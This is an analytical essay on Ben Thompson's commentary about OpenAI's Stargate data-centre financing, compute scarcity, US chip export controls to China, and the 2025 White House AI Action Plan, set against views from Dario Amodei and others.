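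OpenAI was the tenant, so the financing came to depend on the same bet as the venture. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described a possible guarantee from Nvidia, OpenAI's main chip supplier, for a campus in Ohio. *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that this project alone could cost more than $500 billion. That is more than the partners had announced for all of Stargate. In August, OpenAI leased the campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

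Nvidia's final commitment was narrower than first reported. It put $1.5 billion into SB Energy and backed a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts, about half the campus (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). The need for a guarantee suggests that lenders wanted more security than OpenAI and SoftBank could offer alone. By backing the project, Nvidia is also helping to finance a buyer of its own chips, so if OpenAI struggled, Nvidia could lose both a customer and the money it had pledged.

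### What existed by late 2026

In September 2025 the partners announced five more sites. SoftBank (2025) said that these, together with Abilene and some projects with the cloud company CoreWeave, brought Stargate to nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. It expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule. These figures were plans and commitments, much larger than what the partners had built, though OpenAI had already begun running early workloads at Abilene. The announcement also called Stargate OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", whereas in January it had been a new company with a chairman. The name now covered most of OpenAI's large data-centre deals, regardless of who paid for them.

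The sites show how the partners spread the cost. In New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* reports that the site was still under construction in September 2026 and projects that it will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028. In Shackelford County, Texas, Vantage Data Centers is building a campus called Stargate Frontier. Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter that construction was well under way in October 2026 and that in November the state permitted a 2,582-megawatt gas plant to power the campus. The previous permit, for 709 megawatts, had covered less than half of what the campus needed.

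Progress was slower than OpenAI needed. In July, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) relayed an assessment that the project faced serious risks and had not yet shown it could turn a $500 billion idea into working infrastructure. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that by September the two companies were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were lagging. That is not much more than the roughly 19 megawatts that SemiAnalysis thinks OpenAI used at the Iowa site where it trained GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

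Thompson was therefore only partly right to describe SoftBank as the investor that would pay when Microsoft would not. By late 2026 Oracle, Vantage, Nvidia and their lenders were carrying much of the risk, and not all of them needed OpenAI to be first. A landlord or chip owner can do well if OpenAI pays its bills, or if another tenant would take the space.

### Scarce computing power

By 2026 Thompson was less concerned with whether anyone would use the data centres than with who would get the capacity. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, from April, argues that the main cost AI companies face is opportunity cost, because a chip serving one customer cannot serve another. Microsoft had just missed investors' expectations for Azure because it kept chips for its own products and researchers. Its finance chief said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if she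 had given it all the processors that came online in the previous two quarters.

OpenAI told investors that month that its early push for computing power gave it an advantage over Anthropic. Thompson credited OpenAI for investing despite widespread scepticism but doubted that the advantage would be decisive. He bet that "owning demand will ultimately trump owning supply", because a company with the most compelling products earns the money to buy capacity from others. He pointed to Anthropic's deal for a large share of Google's chips. He also raised the best objection to his own argument, asking "does supply matter most?" if more computing is what makes products better.

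Thompson worried more about how OpenAI would use its capacity. In his weekly summary, he wrote that the biggest loser from the shortage might be the "serially unfocused" OpenAI. In January, in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, he had still called ChatGPT the company's most valuable asset and recalled once arguing that OpenAI could stop making models altogether. In April he wrote that its hundreds of millions of consumers were also a burden until advertising paid for them, because they used chip capacity that OpenAI could sell to businesses at a higher price.

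Thompson went further in *AI on the Ballot* (2026), published in November after midterm elections in which candidates of both parties had campaigned against data centres. He argued that political permission was becoming the hardest limit on AI, after shortages of chips, memory and power. Many theories assumed that AI would become a commodity, he wrote, but he thought "scarcity for much longer than we expected" was just as likely. This weakens the reasoning he had attributed to Microsoft in 2025. If nobody can build enough data centres, existing ones keep their value for longer, even if the models running in them are interchangeable.

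Scarcity makes Stargate look better as a purchase of capacity, particularly at sites that already have permits. Texas approved the gas plant for Stargate Frontier shortly before a governor who had promised to pause data-centre permits took office. But scarcity helps OpenAI only where it has working buildings or buildings it can finish, and in September it had too few of either. Thompson also noted that credit was tightening, which matters because Stargate relies on borrowing.

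The same article partly supports his older worry about the race. Anthropic's filing for a share sale had shown high profit margins on inference, so its enormous computing costs lay mainly in research and development, which includes experiments of the kind DeepSeek left out of its $5.576 million figure. Competition between the labs determines how much each spends on research and development, and Thompson thought this spending had been on course to exceed revenue. Limits on construction might therefore improve the labs' finances by forcing them all to slow down. They would also make it harder for the labs to build their own data centres and leave them dependent on the largest cloud companies, including Microsoft, so Thompson concluded that big tech would win again.

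## The AI Action Plan and the choice to compete

Thompson ended *DeepSeek FAQ* in January 2025 with a choice for the United States. It could add to its defences by widening chip controls and requiring companies to ask permission to sell chips and chipmaking machines, or it could "actually give ourself permission to compete". He saw logical reasons for the defensive course but wanted the country to compete. Six months later the White House published the AI Action Plan, which contains much of both approaches. Thompson also went from accepting the chip controls to welcoming their partial removal during the year.

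### Chip controls from January to December 2025

The AI diffusion rule, which extended the chip controls in January, limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Thompson worried about the precedent it set and, according to the summary of his 14 January Update, about its second-order effects.

Two weeks later he wrote in Stratechery that the US was "justified in keeping" chips "away from China". Chips can be embargoed because they are physical objects, unlike software or know-how. America's lead in hardware mattered more as its lead in software shrank.

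In the same passage, Thompson described how DeepSeek's engineers worked around the H800's slow links, a result of the export controls. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or 15%, just to manage communication. Nvidia's standard programming tools don't allow that, so they wrote in a lower-level language. Thompson thought this made sense only for a company that couldn't get better chips, and he expected the same methods to work on Huawei's Ascend chips. He objected most to the mindset behind the controls, which he called competing through "the denial of innovation in the past", but he conceded that DeepSeek would have done better with more computing power.

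By 25 February Thompson wanted to end the ban on selling chips to China. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* based the argument on Taiwan, which China claims and where TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. A war would destroy TSMC's factories, so China has a reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs them. The controls had weakened that reason by pushing Chinese companies towards SMIC, a chipmaker in China, while American AI companies came to depend on TSMC completely. Thompson also thought China had been content to wait because its relative strength grew every year, but would do better to attack early if the US seemed about to develop AI of military importance while China was cut off from the chips.

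He therefore proposed letting Chinese companies, including Huawei, make chips at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best products. At the same time, the US would close the loopholes in its controls on chipmaking machines so that SMIC could not catch up. Both measures were meant to keep China dependent on Taiwan. He also wanted subsidies for American factories making older kinds of chips, and several forms of help for Intel's factories, until the US no longer depended on Taiwan.

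Thompson had made the Taiwan argument before. In 2020, after Trump barred Huawei from using TSMC, he warned that the move made TSMC's factories less of a deterrent. DeepSeek led him to doubt that the US could cut China off, though he admitted that ending the ban would "without question" unleash Chinese AI. Thompson, who has lived in Taipei on and off for more than two decades, also called parts of his plan distasteful or even dangerous. In a follow-up Update, according to Stratechery's *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs*, he conceded that ending the ban might be a mistake, and hoped that people who wanted more controls would admit that they could be wrong too.

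The plan works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies become dependent again. Thompson expected Huawei to choose TSMC's better chips once it had the option, but Chinese officials could overrule the company, and tighter controls on machines would strengthen their reasons for wanting their own industry. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* raises this problem with the Trump administration's decision in July to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China. It argues that the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance, which the Biden controls had greatly accelerated.

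The H20 is a version of Nvidia's H200 with less computing power and memory bandwidth, designed to meet the export rules. In August the administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell such chips in return for 15% of the revenue. According to Stratechery's summary of an Update that week, Thompson called the payment "dubious" but thought policy overall was "headed in the right direction". The summary doesn't include his reasons for doubting the payment. One obvious objection is that giving the Treasury a share of the revenue doesn't reduce any danger the sales pose to national security.

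Later that month the government took a stake in Intel. Thompson called this a terrible idea but also the least bad way to make Intel's factories viable. That view fits the trade-offs he had accepted in February.

In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. Thompson agreed with the decision, and Stratechery's summary describes it as "a return to longstanding U.S. policy". The Update's title refers to a "sliding scale", a policy under which China may buy chips somewhat behind the best, with the limit rising as technology improves. Biden had fixed the limit, so the gap between the chips China could buy and the best ones would grow with each new generation. Trump's decision did not go as far as Thompson's February proposal, because Nvidia already had better chips than the H200 and Huawei remained shut out of TSMC.

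### What the plan contains

The White House grouped the plan's actions under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote the plan, according to Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, a newsletter account by someone who worked on the plan. Most of the actions are recommendations to agencies, which have to write the rules or find the money.

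The deregulation section of AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) criticises the Biden order for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Agencies were to ask businesses which federal rules hindered AI and then revise or repeal them. They were also to review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders for theories of liability that burdened AI. States could still pass "prudent" laws, but agencies with discretionary AI funding were to consider each state's rules and limit funding where those rules might make it less effective.

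The administration argued that start-ups can use open-weight models without depending on a supplier, and that businesses can run them on data too sensitive to send elsewhere. It also saw strategic value in having American models become global standards. It left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights. Its main practical proposal was a financial market for computing power, with spot and forward contracts like those for commodities, so that academics and start-ups wouldn't need long leases with the big cloud companies.

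The plan offers data centres exemptions from environmental review, faster permits and federal land. It would keep existing power plants from closing early and connect dependable new sources, including geothermal and nuclear power. It also promises to bring chipmaking back to the US without "bad deals for the American taxpayer".

Under the plan, the Commerce Department was to help groups of companies sell complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It would also look into using location checks on advanced chips to detect smuggling, work with intelligence agencies on enforcement, and write new export controls on the components of chipmaking machines. If allies sold China what the US withheld, Washington could respond with tariffs or by extending its export rules to foreign products.

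The plan's safety measures are more substantial than its deregulatory language suggests. CAISI, the renamed federal testing body, was to work with developers to evaluate leading models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead a programme on controlling AI systems and on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output. Laboratories with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

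Another provision limits federal purchases of large language models to developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Under the plan, NIST would also remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks.

### The plan beside Thompson's published positions

Thompson does not appear to have published an opinion on the plan. Stratechery's weekly summaries for late July list no article devoted to it, and the selection for the week of 28 July covers the design company Figma, the semiconductor supply chain and whether Trump was softening on China. Thompson may have discussed the plan on his podcasts Sharp Tech or Dithering, and it would have been a natural subject for Sharp China, which is also part of the Stratechery subscription. No public summary attributes an opinion of it to him.

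The table compares the plan with positions he had already published. The last column is a comparison, not his own assessment.

| Provision | Thompson's earlier position | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal federal rules that hinder AI | Regulate after the invention; stop campaigning for rules | Agreement |
| Encourage open-weight models | A model no better than DeepSeek's has no excuse to be closed | Agreement, though he went further |
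| Export American AI systems to allies | Keep Nvidia, not Huawei, in control of the chip market | Agreement |
| Control components of chipmaking machines | Close the loopholes in controls on these machines | Agreement |
| Deny adversaries AI chips and track where chips go | Let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best | Conflict |
| Bring back chipmaking at little cost to taxpayers | Subsidise American factories heavily | Same aim, conflict over money |
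| Speed up permits and power for data centres | China is much better at building both | Same concern, silence on these remedies |
| Test models and fund interpretability research | None on these programmes | Silence |
| Buy only models free of ideological bias | None on federal purchasing | Silence |

Thompson's position on AI chips was closer to the administration's actions than to its written plan. The plan describes denying adversaries computing power as a matter of national security, yet Trump had agreed to the H20 sales that same month. Alvarez & Marsal (2025) noted the contrast between the 15% deal and the plan's proposals for wider controls. Olson (2025), in *The White House's AI Plan Is a Gift to Big Tech*, thought the administration was making a very optimistic bet that it could stay ahead while still selling advanced chips to China. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about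 the White House AI Action Plan* described the controls on machine components as aggressive and at odds with the warmer trade talks then under way. These controls are also the part of the plan closest to Thompson's February article.

Olson's title poses a problem for Thompson's argument that regulation protects incumbents, which implies that deregulation should expose them to competition. But large companies can also gain from deregulation, particularly when it comes with federal land and quick permits for data centres that few others can afford. The provisions on open models and computing markets would do more for start-ups. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) described the support for open-source AI as surprising and as a possible opportunity for middle powers such as Britain.

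Some people who worry about AI safety were relieved. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, thezvi wrote that the plan was far better than expected and that its proposals were much better than its rhetoric. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* called it "surprisingly encouraging" compared with what many had feared, but pointed out that companies still had no duty to evaluate their models and that the research might get little money.

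Thompson came closest to a reply five months before the plan, when he wrote in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* that safety concerns "are moot when you can just run DeepSeek". That argument applies, at most, to models no more capable than DeepSeek's. The administration wanted to test stronger models because it reasoned that risks in the best American ones show what adversaries will soon have.

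In a footnote to the same article, Thompson said he thought xAI's Grok 3 had received relatively little training from human feedback, yet on the surface it had the political sensibilities of Tumblr, a left-leaning social network. He suggested that a model's politics might come from the internet text it learns from rather than from later adjustments by its developer. If so, the rule against "top-down" ideological bias would miss much of the problem, and a developer would have to intervene from the top down to correct it.

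### The case for withholding chips

Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* within days of Thompson's January article. He argued that DeepSeek's low costs roughly matched the usual yearly fall in the cost of training, so they did not show that export controls had failed. He expected labs to spend the savings on better models and still want more chips. He also thought that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and would perhaps happen by 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might obtain tens of thousands of chips, he wrote, but effective controls could keep China from getting millions. Sharp Tech linked to the essay in the notes for an episode that returned to export controls.

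An issue brief from ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, attributes the disagreement to different expectations about how soon major advances will come. If they come soon, a shortage of chips could stop China from using AI on a large scale, even if it copies the best models. If they take ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry, and the controls will mostly have cost Nvidia revenue. The brief places Thompson among the sceptics who stress the long run.

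That doesn't quite describe Thompson, who also wrote in January that AGI seemed close. By ICLE's reasoning, he should have favoured the controls. He came to oppose them because he feared what China might do to Taiwan if they worked. Amodei was more concerned about what China could do with powerful AI. Their dispute therefore depends partly on how Beijing would react to falling behind, which is much harder to measure than chip sales.

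Opponents of the H200 decision thought Trump was giving away too much. In *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, thezvi argued that America's "vastly superior access to compute" is its greatest advantage in AI, and wanted strict limits on the number of chips sold if the sales went ahead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also thought the quantity mattered more than the announcement. It wrote that selling millions of chips could upend the race, while small shipments used as leverage would have much less effect. Thompson endorses the decision in his summary without mentioning how many chips would be sold.

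Evidence from 2026 supports Amodei's point that the controls have restricted Chinese labs' computing power. The labs "talk about it all the time", according to an expert quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions after demand for its Kimi K3 model exceeded its capacity. This is weaker evidence by itself, because American labs were short of capacity too.

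Chinese labs came close to the frontier despite the shortage. Kimi K3 approached the best American models, and Alibaba described its new model, Qwen3.8 Max, as second only to Anthropic's Fable 5. The controls seem to have limited how much AI Chinese companies can run more than the quality of their best models. They may also have encouraged those companies to publish weights, because a lab that can't serve every customer can still gain influence by letting others run its model.

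### Thompson's answer in 2026

In July 2026, Thompson responded to the alarm over Kimi K3 in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. He mainly argued that a free model still costs money to run, and he didn't discuss chip controls. When a model's weights are published, users avoid the fixed cost of the research, but every answer still requires computing. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, half the $30 that OpenAI charged for Sol. If Kimi needs twice as many tokens as Sol to solve a problem, the output costs the same, and Kimi reportedly did use significantly more.

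Thompson expected intelligence to become a commodity for many tasks, with profits going to whoever can supply it most cheaply. In his example, three suppliers can each make ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 per unit, and buyers want 25 units at $20 each. The first supplier makes a profit of $100 and the second makes $50. The third sells its five units at cost, so it earns nothing towards its research or debts and eventually goes bankrupt. Thompson thought OpenAI and Anthropic probably had among the lowest costs for the most capable models, thanks to their scale and efficiency, so they would survive Chinese competition.

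This argument is hard to reconcile with his support for selling H200s. Better chips lower the cost of running a model, and more chips let a company serve more customers, so the sales would help Chinese labs in the kind of competition he expects American labs to win. His February article offers a possible defence, which is that Chinese companies using Nvidia's chips have less reason to develop alternatives with Huawei.

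Thompson thought China was releasing open models strategically, because it leads in manufacturing and robotics, which both become more valuable when AI is cheap. He saw a danger in Americans relying on Chinese open models, above all for cybersecurity, and traced part of the problem to distillation, or training one model on another's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid other developers to do this with their models. American makers of open models have to comply, but Chinese labs distil anyway. Thinking Machines, an American lab, had used Chinese models to help train its own, so it was learning indirectly from the leading American labs.

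Thompson wanted Congress to declare that collecting data to train models is fair use under copyright law, and to stop AI companies from banning distillation, at least by other American companies. The Action Plan supports open models but doesn't address distillation. Marginal Revolution's *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* (2026) quoted his conclusion with approval. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* reports that Amodei, by contrast, called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, though he opposed a ban on open weights. It says he also called for restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Thompson had also asked for tighter controls on the equipment.

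Thompson's proposal would make it easier for American companies to free-ride, as he described it in January 2025, on the leading labs' investment. He was less worried about this by 2026 because he expected revenue from running models to grow much faster than the cost of training them, and the leaders would still have a head start of some months on each model. If training costs rise faster than he expects, the labs will have less reason to pay for advances that everyone else is allowed to copy.
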